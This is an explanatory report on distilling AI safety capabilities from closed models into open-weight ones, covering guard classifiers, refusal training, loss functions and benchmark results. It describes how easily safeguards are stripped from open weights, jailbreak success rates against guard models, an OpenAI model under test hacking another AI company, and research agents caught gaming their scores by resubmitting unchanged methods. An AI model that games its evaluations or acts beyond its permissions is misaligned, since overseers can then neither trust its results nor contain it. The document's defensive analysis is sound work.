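# Distilling safety capability from closed AI models into open ones: cost, access and dual use

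## What does it mean to move defence capability from closed models to open ones?

Defence capability is any skill of an AI model that protects people or systems, such as recognising a harmful message, declining a harmful request, resisting manipulation, or finding and fixing a flaw in software. Much of the strongest defence capability is in closed models, which a few companies own and everyone else can only query. Researchers and smaller firms have begun copying parts of it into open models, which anyone can download. They usually do this by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This raises questions about quality, price and permission, and also about security, because attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can.

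### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others send text to the model and get text back through a paid or approved service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, within the terms of the licence.

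An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Outsiders can therefore run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

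A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way. The model has more than three million downloads a month, and existing copies would go on working even if OpenAI took down the download page.

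### Teacher, student and distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on answers supplied by a teacher model. Suppose a small charity runs an online forum and wants to catch abusive posts. It sends 1,000 old messages to a closed model, the teacher, and asks it to label each one "allowed" or "not allowed". The charity then shows the same messages to a small open-weight model, the student, compares its labels with the teacher's, and adjusts its weights slightly so that the two agree more often. After several passes through the messages, the student can label new ones on the charity's own computer, without the closed model.

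The charity has copied the teacher's behaviour without seeing its weights, and the student has not learned the teacher's rule in explicit form. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that classifiers trained on labelled examples never see the written policy and have to infer it from what the examples have in common. If the 1,000 messages contain no threats written in slang, the student has little basis for recognising one.

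If the teacher mislabels 40 of the 1,000 messages, the student will tend to learn those errors too. If the charity then tests the student on 200 new messages labelled by the same teacher, copied errors will count as correct answers and the score will overstate the student's accuracy. Someone other than the teacher therefore needs to label the test messages.

Real projects follow the same pattern at a larger scale. *GLiGuard* (2026), an open safety classifier, was trained on an existing dataset to which OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 added labels for the type of harm in each unsafe example. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm, then trained a range of small students on the result. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, was itself an open-weight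 model, so the project shows the technique without the complications of a closed one. It was chosen because it scored highest of several candidates on a test set of 6,361 examples whose labels came from elsewhere, but its macro-F1 was only 0.517. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms, and macro-F1 is the average over categories. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would still make many mistakes, which is why the separate test set matters.

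Many recent teacher models give more than a label, because they write out intermediate steps before a final answer. This reasoning trace is rich training material, since a student model can learn from the steps as well as the answer. Closed services often hide the trace or show only a summary.

Distillation is the main way to move defence capability from closed models to open ones, but there are others. A developer may publish an open version of its own internal tool, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Outsiders may also rebuild a method from its published description. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, is an open-weight classifier modelled on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use a written set of rules to generate their own training examples. Anthropic had described that system in print but never released its weights.

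### Three kinds of defence capability

A guard model is a separate model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it as allowed or disallowed under some policy. It usually stands in front of another model. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for instance, checks a user's message before the main model receives it, and the surrounding software can then block the message, log it or pass it to a person. Obvious cases are easy to label, but a security student's question about malware may share nearly all its words with a criminal's, so a guard that relies on vocabulary will block both.

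In refusal training, the developer trains the main model itself to decline harmful requests, without using a second model. A distiller copies this behaviour by training the student model on the teacher's refusals.

Cybersecurity skill is the ability to find flaws in software, work out how serious they are, and repair them. Distilling it copies competence at a technical task.

These capabilities differ greatly in how useful they are to someone with bad intentions. A guard model outputs a label, so it cannot write malware or explain a poison. It can still be misused directly, because a classifier that applies whatever policy its operator writes will also apply a censor's. An attacker might also study a published guard to get past others like it, but the weights themselves add no new ability to attack anything.

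Refusal training adds nothing dangerous to a model, but a model trained to refuse help with a weapon may still be able to provide it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. How much harm follows depends on the model's capability, and very little on how good its refusals were before they were removed.

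Cybersecurity skill is the hard case because it is dual use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Defenders and intruders both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. AISI's test tasks put vulnerability research and exploitation under one heading. Casper and colleagues treat offensive hacking and defensive security as so closely intertwined that they leave open whether developers can keep one out of a model's training data without losing the other. A student model that becomes better at defence has probably become better at attack too, even if it is labelled as a defensive model.

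### Reasons to copy, and reasons to hesitate

Cost is the clearest reason to want a local copy. A service that checks every message with a closed model pays the provider each time, whereas the user of an open-weight model pays only for computing. Speed is another reason. Cruz Filho and colleagues observed that current open guards have between one and nine billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor. One of their student models answers in about 24 milliseconds.

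The second pressure is privacy, which may be decisive for a hospital or a law firm because its records often cannot leave the organisation. AISI counts private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open weights. Advocates tend to overlook that distillation can still require sending some data to an outside company. In the forum example, the charity sent out 1,000 messages once to have them labelled. An organisation that can never share its data has to build its training set from public or invented messages, which may not resemble its own.

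Tse and colleagues observe that some research on how models reach their outputs requires direct access to the weights, which a closed service does not give. They also list the advantages to security teams of running models on their own infrastructure for incident response, the work that follows a break-in. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported one such break-in, in which an OpenAI model under test hacked another AI company. A security team with its own copy of a model does not depend on a provider that might change the model or withdraw it. The alternative is a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a closed model with fewer restrictions. The developer still controls the model and decides who counts as vetted.

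Copying from a closed model may not be necessary. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models on real posts from the social network Bluesky, using the decisions of Bluesky's own moderation service, and found open-weight reasoning models as accurate as proprietary ones without extra training. For ordinary moderation, an adequate model may already be free to download. In that case, distillation is worthwhile only if it makes the model smaller and faster, or adds a harder skill that open models lack.

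The teacher model's developer may forbid distillation through terms of use that prohibit training other models on its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, such as a company shrinking its own model, from adversarial distillation, which the teacher's developer has not authorised and the distiller conceals. The Forum worries mostly about people who copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Copying only the safety measures is nearly the reverse, but it may violate the same terms of use.

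An open model trained on a closed model's careful answers may also become less safe, even when the training data gives good reason to expect improvement. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on the answers that OpenAI's closed o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, hoping to pass on its caution. Two of the three became measurably less safe. The worst gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of the test prompts before training and 21.6% afterwards, compared with 3.1% for o1-mini. The third model's small rise was within the range of chance.

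Attackers can download whatever defenders can. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. Tse and colleagues reason that the added risk is minimal if equivalent tools are already cheap and easy to get. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that can do something no available tool can.

### An operator's guard and a removable safeguard

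Warnings about open models often rest on how easily users can remove safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users of open-weight models can "trivially" disable external safeguards such as content filters. This is correct but easy to misapply, because it describes what the person who controls the machine can do.

An open guard model protects a deployment only if whoever runs it wants to keep the guard. A bank might run an open-weight assistant on its own servers, with an open guard model that checks each customer's message before the assistant can reply. Customers have no access to either model's weights. The bank could easily switch the guard off, but it installed the guard for its own protection and has no wish to. Someone who wants help with fraud could run the same two models on his own laptop and simply delete the guard.

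Anyone can delete an open guard, but that is no objection to using one in the bank's position, because the bank wants the guard to stay in place. The opposite mistake is at least as common. A developer publishes a powerful open-weight model with an excellent guard and presents the guard as an answer to misuse, although a determined user can remove it on his own computer. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that safeguards shipped with open weights are trivial to disable, but that they still help to prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give product builders something to build on.

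The same split applies to refusal training, because the man with the laptop can retrain the assistant and the bank's customers cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so and limits its concern to highly motivated ones. But one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards.

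Safety training can sometimes be removed from closed models too. Many providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own service for less than $0.20. The demonstration shows that whether safety training can be removed depends on who may alter the weights, and that "closed" is only a rough guide to this. But a provider can screen what its customers train on and shut accounts that abuse the service, and no one can do either once someone else has downloaded the weights. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched.

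## How is a safety skill distilled from a closed model?

The charity in the forum example needed a teacher, a student and 1,000 old messages. A team building a guard model for real use follows the same plan but makes more decisions. It writes a policy, collects prompts, queries the teacher, filters the answers, trains the student, sets a decision threshold and tests the result on data the student has never seen. Mistakes in even the first step affect later ones, because a vague policy makes the teacher's labels inconsistent.

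### The policy and the prompts

A policy defines unacceptable content and sorts it into categories of harm. *GLiGuard* has 14, ranging from violence and weapons to unlicensed medical or legal advice, with an "other" category for the rest. Narrow categories let an operator handle harms differently, for example by sending a message about self-harm to a counsellor but only logging one about copyright. But they leave fewer training examples for each category. Borderline cases are a bigger problem than the number of categories. Fastino Labs, the company behind GLiGuard, looked at "unsafe" prompts that the model had missed in an OpenAI benchmark. All those it examined were first-person accounts of an injury or past self-harm. Whether a moderator should flag such an account depends on the purpose of the moderation. If the policy doesn't address this, the label depends on the teacher model.

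The prompts have to cover the whole policy, including borderline cases. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training set that GLiGuard and several other guards use. Language models wrote nearly nine in ten of its 86,759 items, and only 1,888 come from logs of real conversations. The set includes harmless prompts that look harmful, so that a student model does not judge by vocabulary alone. Even so, GLiGuard flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation.

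In *GuardFormer*, an automated pipeline generates both policies and prompts that comply with or break them. Small guards trained on this synthetic data beat guards trained on real data, even on custom policies. This suggests that a wide range of policies may matter more than realistic wording.

### Querying the teacher and filtering the answers

The team next sends each prompt to the teacher with the policy and asks for a label. To save money, it can send only some of the data. Fastino asked GPT-4.1 to categorise only the items that the WildGuard dataset marked unsafe, and automatically labelled the rest "benign". Any harmful item that the dataset had wrongly marked safe therefore stayed mislabelled. GPT-4.1 also chose only one category per item, although the student can predict several at once, so a message that is both hateful and threatening trains the student to treat one of those harms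 as absent.

Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced most of the safe and unsafe labels in the dataset's training set, although Fastino describes the labels as human annotations. People then checked a sample of 500 items, and the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the sample for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and only 82% for harmful responses. People labelled all of the separate test set. GLiGuard therefore learned its safe and unsafe labels largely from GPT-4 and its harm categories from another closed model.

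A closed teacher may also decline to answer. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose closed models as classifiers, and their rejection rates ranged from 25% of requests (GPT-4) to 46% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), apparently because the text to be classified was itself harmful. Newer models may behave differently. A team that discards rejected items loses many of the most harmful examples, while one that counts every rejection as "harmful", as *GuardReasoner* did when scoring these models, mislabels harmless prompts that only look dangerous.

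The answers that do come back need filtering. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) gave a teacher model the correct labels, had it write out reasons for them, and read 100 of these traces by hand. Many were repetitive or rambling, and some mentioned the label the teacher had been given. The last fault is the most serious, because the student model won't have the correct label when it is in use. The team used pattern-matching rules and a second language model to find bad traces, then had the teacher write them again.

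Labels are harder to check by eye, so Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, used a classifier's errors to find suspicious ones. They trained the classifier, deleted the examples it still got badly wrong, and trained again. F1 rose on all four test sets, most usefully from 0.49 to 0.59 on a set of real chatbot conversations. But on two of the sets, the classifier became slightly worse at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. An example the classifier still gets wrong after training may be mislabelled or just difficult, and this filter removes both kinds.

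### One message through the loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. This number is the loss. For each message the student computes a score $z_i$ for every possible label $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the teacher has supplied only a label $c$, which is a hard label, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

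$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln p_c$$

Suppose a forum user writes "Come near my house again and you'll regret it", and the possible labels are *threat*, *harassment* and *allowed*. The teacher model labels it *threat*. The untrained student gives the three labels scores of 1, 0 and 1, in that order, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The student's loss is −ln 0.422, or 0.86. If the student had given *threat* a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11.

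Training then moves each score in proportion to the gap between its target and the student's probability. The target for *threat* is 1, so its score goes up by 0.58. The other targets are 0, so the score for *harassment* goes down by 0.16 and the score for *allowed* by 0.42. Making these changes in one step would raise the student's probability for *threat* to 0.65 and lower the loss to 0.43. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps, and averages over many messages.

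A hard label looks the same whether the teacher was almost certain or nearly undecided. Soft labels keep the difference, because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher's scores were 4, 2 and 0, which give 0.867 for *threat*, 0.117 for *harassment* and 0.016 for *allowed*. The small values carry information too: the teacher finds harassment a far more plausible reading than an innocent one. To make them count for more, distillers divide all the scores by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

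$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 2$ the teacher's probabilities $q$ flatten to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student's probabilities $p$ become 0.384, 0.233 and 0.384. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance between the two sets, and is zero when they match:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here it comes to 0.248. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard combined loss, in which a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between soft and hard labels:

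$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q^{(T)} \,\|\, p^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{hard}}$$

The factor $T^2$ is there because flattening the probabilities also shrinks the adjustments they produce. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss for this message is 0.5 × 4 × 0.248 + 0.5 × 0.86, or about 0.93. The two kinds of label pull the student in different directions:

| Label | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Change in score from the hard label | Change in score from soft labels ($T = 2$) |
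|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.867 | 0.422 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| Harassment | 0.117 | 0.155 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Allowed | 0.016 | 0.422 | −0.42 | −0.59 |

The hard label lowers the student's score for *harassment*, the teacher's second choice. The soft labels barely change that score and lower the score for *allowed* more.

### Why closed services usually leave only hard labels

Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities, but most closed services return only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes text-only access as the practical reality with GPT-5 and Claude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without the probabilities, the target becomes 1 for the word the teacher produced and 0 for every other word, so the soft-label loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy.

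Some closed models do return word probabilities. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for GPT-4.1-nano's 20 most likely next words and their probabilities worked. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that those models returned probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so probabilities are missing for the teacher's strongest behaviour.

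*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that matching probabilities word by word also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same units, which models from different companies usually don't do. This matters for a student that has to write like its teacher, but hardly at all for a guard, because its two possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe" however each model splits text. A team with text-only access to a teacher could approximate soft labels by asking the same question repeatedly. If 14 of 20 answers are *threat*, the team can estimate the teacher's probability for that label at roughly 0.7, for 20 times the price of a single answer.

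### Training a small part of the student

Retraining every weight in a large student takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues did it for a student with eight billion parameters and needed about 271 gigabytes across four specialised processors. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. The distiller freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

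$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. $B$ has 4,096 rows but only a few columns, say 8, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as $W_0$, but together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The number 8 is the rank, which limits how many independent ways the correction can change the layer, and learning to sort messages under a policy appears to need only a few.

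An adapter mainly reduces the memory needed for training. A common training algorithm stores three extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and with an adapter it needs them for only a small fraction of the model. Training time falls by less because the computer still has to run the whole model on every example. After training, the distiller can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the student runs as fast as before. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained its students this way on 4,000 teacher responses, using only the teacher's text. GLiGuard has only 0.3 billion parameters, so Fastino could train all of them.

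### The decision threshold

A trained guard gives each message a probability of harm, and the operator has to decide how high it must be before the software blocks the message. The answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a miss, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the probability exceeds

$$\tau = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

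A forum that considers a missed threat four times as bad as a wrongly blocked message should block messages whose predicted probability of harm is above 0.2. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 30 in every 100 messages scored at 0.3 are harmful. Fastino found that early versions of GLiGuard were overconfident and changed the training loss to discourage extreme predictions.

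Fastino then fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every task and benchmark. It also tried a rule that counts a message as unsafe if the model predicts any harm category, even when the main verdict is "safe", which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on a benchmark of plainly harmful requests but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's benchmark, which has many borderline cases. Average F1 rose by 0.7 points over five prompt benchmarks and did not change for responses. Since Fastino picked the rule by comparing results on the benchmarks it reports, even the 0.7-point gain is probably slightly overstated. A team should make such choices on a separate validation set and use the test set only at the end.

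### Testing on data the student has not seen

Testing a student on held-back training data shows whether it has memorised its examples, but that data has the same style and gaps as the rest. Data from another source provides a harder test. *ReasoningShield* (2025) tested GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues' guard, on the written reasoning of other models, a kind of text it had not trained on. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 80.6 F1, compared with 87.5 for a guard one-eighth the size that had trained on such reasoning.

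Test labels are also less reliable than scores reported to one decimal place suggest. In the WildGuard test set, agreement among the three annotators on whether responses were harmful was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fastino found benchmark prompts with labels that are hard to defend. "How much is a fatal dose?" is labelled safe, while a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's licence number is labelled unsafe.

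Correcting the labels can introduce bias. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark and asked three annotators to relabel them after showing them GuardReasoner's answer and explanation. With the new labels, GuardReasoner's score on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's rose only from 78.0 to 81.3. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but the annotators saw GuardReasoner's explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors. GPT-4o's errors did not get the same review.

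### Copying labels, explanations or probabilities

Enough labels alone can bring a small student close to the best guard models when the policy is fixed and the verdict is simple. GLiGuard averages 87.7 F1 on prompts and 82.7 on responses. The best scores among the much larger guards Fastino compared it with are 89.4 and 84.1, from models with seven and eight billion parameters.

GuardReasoner copies explanations. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt, a response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps that lead from the text to the labels. They did this for about 127,000 examples and trained three open-weight models to produce the explanation $R$ and then the labels $Y$ for a prompt $X$ and response $S$:

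$$L = -\ln P(R, Y \mid X, S)$$

The loss is again cross-entropy, summed over every word of the explanation as well as the verdict. GPT-4o only wrote explanations to justify labels it was given, and did not judge whether anything was harmful. These explanations are not the hidden reasoning that closed services withhold. The labels treated as correct do not come purely from people, because two-thirds of the examples are from the WildGuard training set.

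In a further round, Liu and colleagues had each student answer the same question several times, selected the questions that had drawn both right and wrong answers, and trained the student to prefer the right ones. This added 0.7 points for the largest model. That model's final F1 averaged 84.1 across three tasks, against 78.6 for its teacher, GPT-4o, when asked to reason step by step. Part of the gap arose because the student, unlike GPT-4o, had trained on data from the same sources as several of the tests. On OpenAI's benchmark, which was not among those sources, GPT-4o led by 76.8 to 72.0.

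How much of the gain comes from the explanations is also uncertain. With labels alone, the same eight-billion-parameter model scored 78.9 after training on the WildGuard data and 67.5 after training on the full mixture, so the benefit of explanations is either 4 points or 16, depending on the baseline. Sreedhar and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with one base model and one dataset. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are open, so its full reasoning was available. On standard safety benchmarks, the student trained on reasoning scored 0.841 and the one trained on labels scored 0.832, a difference of less than one point. On custom policies that neither had seen in training, the reasoning-trained student scored 0.878 and the label-trained student 0.845. Explanations seem to help mainly when the rules change after training, perhaps because the student has practised applying a written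 policy and not just recognising forbidden content.

The explanations need not be numerous or long. Sreedhar and colleagues matched the full dataset's result on standard benchmarks with 5,000 examples, and came within about a point and a half with 500. Cutting each explanation from about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a single sentence made no difference on those benchmarks, but lost much of the advantage on custom policies. Length also matters when the model is in use, since GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per decision, while a version trained only on labels writes 17. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a student on a mixture of examples, half with reasoning and half without. When told to skip the reasoning, this student still beat one trained only on labels.

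The older technique is to train the student to copy the teacher's probabilities, using a soft-label loss. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used it to distill Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard with eight billion parameters, into a student with 435 million. This was possible because the teacher's weights were available, and a closed teacher would probably have ruled it out. *HarmAug* also added synthetic examples to the existing training data, labelling each one harmful if the teacher's probability of harm passed a set threshold. The student averaged 0.736 F1 against the teacher's 0.708, with less than a quarter of the computation. It could overtake the teacher because it had also trained on the WildGuard labels. Without the synthetic examples it would have scored 0.727, so they raised F1 by only 0.009. They improved the student's ranking of harmful messages above harmless ones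 by more, raising that score from 0.796 to 0.836.

### The closed model as researcher

A closed model can also help without supplying any training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods for small open-weight models. They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again.

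The rules forbade distillation. No training data could come from Claude or from any other larger model, and a monitoring model read the code before each run to enforce this. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one. For each failure, they kept one further benchmark secret from the agents.

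The leading method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's own summary, the share of the gap closed ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the failure. Nearly three-quarters of the methods drew their training data from the small model's own answers. For deception, the best method recorded the model's replies to plain factual questions, then trained it to give the same replies when a user pressed it to say something else. The small model could already give the honest answer, so training only had to make it do so consistently. This training used a rank-8 adapter and at most 2,600 examples.

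Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over all proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the winners of a long search. The agents' margin over the best human proposal was far smaller. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to see the result as a case for dividing the work between humans and agents.

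The fixes made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases. Scores fell by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, including the two on disguised requests and smuggled instructions, so Anthropic's statement that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. The capability check missed these drops because its samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

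*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, especially in work that is hard to check. Resistance to harmful requests is easier to check than most safety research goals because a benchmark can count the failures. For a skill like this, the closed model can contribute a training recipe that others can read, rerun and apply to a different model, without any of the closed model's outputs in the training data.

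## How much of the teacher's protection does the student keep?

Testers can compare a distilled model with its teacher or with the same model before distillation. For a guard model, the comparison with the teacher is more useful, because the small model it started from usually had little skill at moderation and almost any training improves it. The comparison with the earlier version is more useful for a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, since distillation could make it refuse fewer of them. Open guards have come close to closed models on simple policies, but attempts to copy refusals have been less successful.

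### A guard that reads its policy

Most guards learn one policy during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a written policy along with each message, reasons about how it applies, and gives a verdict, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy. It was released in October 2025 in sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally.

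OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two guards with Safety Reasoner, with the closed model gpt-5-thinking, and with the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI trained them:

| Model | Weights | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
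| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | Closed | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Closed | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the first test, a guard receives several policies with each message and gets credit only if it is right about all of them. Scores near 50% are therefore less bad than they look. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would be right on all five only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. The larger open guard beats gpt-5-thinking by three points and closes 70% of the gap between ordinary gpt-oss-120b and Safety Reasoner. The smaller one closes 57%. These figures measure distillation only loosely, because OpenAI describes the training as teaching the gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy and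 does not mention copying Safety Reasoner's answers. OpenAI also wrote the policies and the test. On the two public datasets, the choice of model matters much less.

The gap is wider with longer policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies averaging 16 to 33 rules, and asked them to list every rule each conversation broke. On a score that gives credit for exact and nearly exact lists, GPT-5.5 averaged 54.2% and the open gpt-oss-safeguard-120b averaged 23.6%. When the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 56.8%. When some rules created exceptions to others, GPT-5.5 fell to 56.8% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b to 12.1%.

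The researchers then presented one rule at a time, together with any other rules that affected it. The open guard's average rose to 52.4%, close to GPT-5.5's 55.5%. The open guard can apply a single rule about as well as the closed model, and fails mainly at working out how thirty rules fit together. An operator can do part of that work in software, but this requires a separate query for each rule. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.5, since its predecessor GPT-5.4 helped write and check the benchmark. The scores also leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the full-policy cases for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

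A smaller open guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026) beat GPT-5.2 on one benchmark of custom policies and lost to it on another. On the benchmark where the open model won, it caught fewer violations than GPT-5.2 (82.2% against 93.8%) but raised fewer false alarms.

### Attacks on the guard itself

Cisco, which sells protective software for AI systems, attacked the two safeguard models and the two ordinary gpt-oss models and measured how often they produced prohibited content. Single-message attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 7.2% against ordinary gpt-oss-120b. Over several turns, the rates were 78.6% and 61.2%. The 20-billion-parameter models did worse, and the safeguard version was again weaker, with a rate of 91.8% over several turns compared with 79.6% for the ordinary version.

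Cisco tested the models as chatbots and acknowledges that this is not their intended role. OpenAI recommends them only for classifying content. The rates measure how readily the models produce harmful text when someone talks to them directly. A bank or forum using gpt-oss-safeguard as a guard needs to know how often a disguised message would get past it, which the rates do not measure.

OpenAI ran its own attacks on the models in chat and also found the smaller safeguard model worse at refusing than its ordinary counterpart, by up to about four points depending on the category. Unlike Cisco, it found the larger one about equal to its counterpart or slightly better. Learning to judge content seems to have slightly weakened at least the smaller model's ability to refuse it.

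### Guards trained on many examples

According to OpenAI's report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard and may be the better choice for complex risks. Two open guards released in 2026 are relevant to this comparison.

Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral AI, has only three billion parameters. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the model returns a score without writing out any reasoning. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the policy is left to the operator because the same text can be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that the model's average F1 on text benchmarks was 84.9%, level with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.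 On a test of policies that differed from those in Shieldstral's training data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1% and Shieldstral scored 91.3%.

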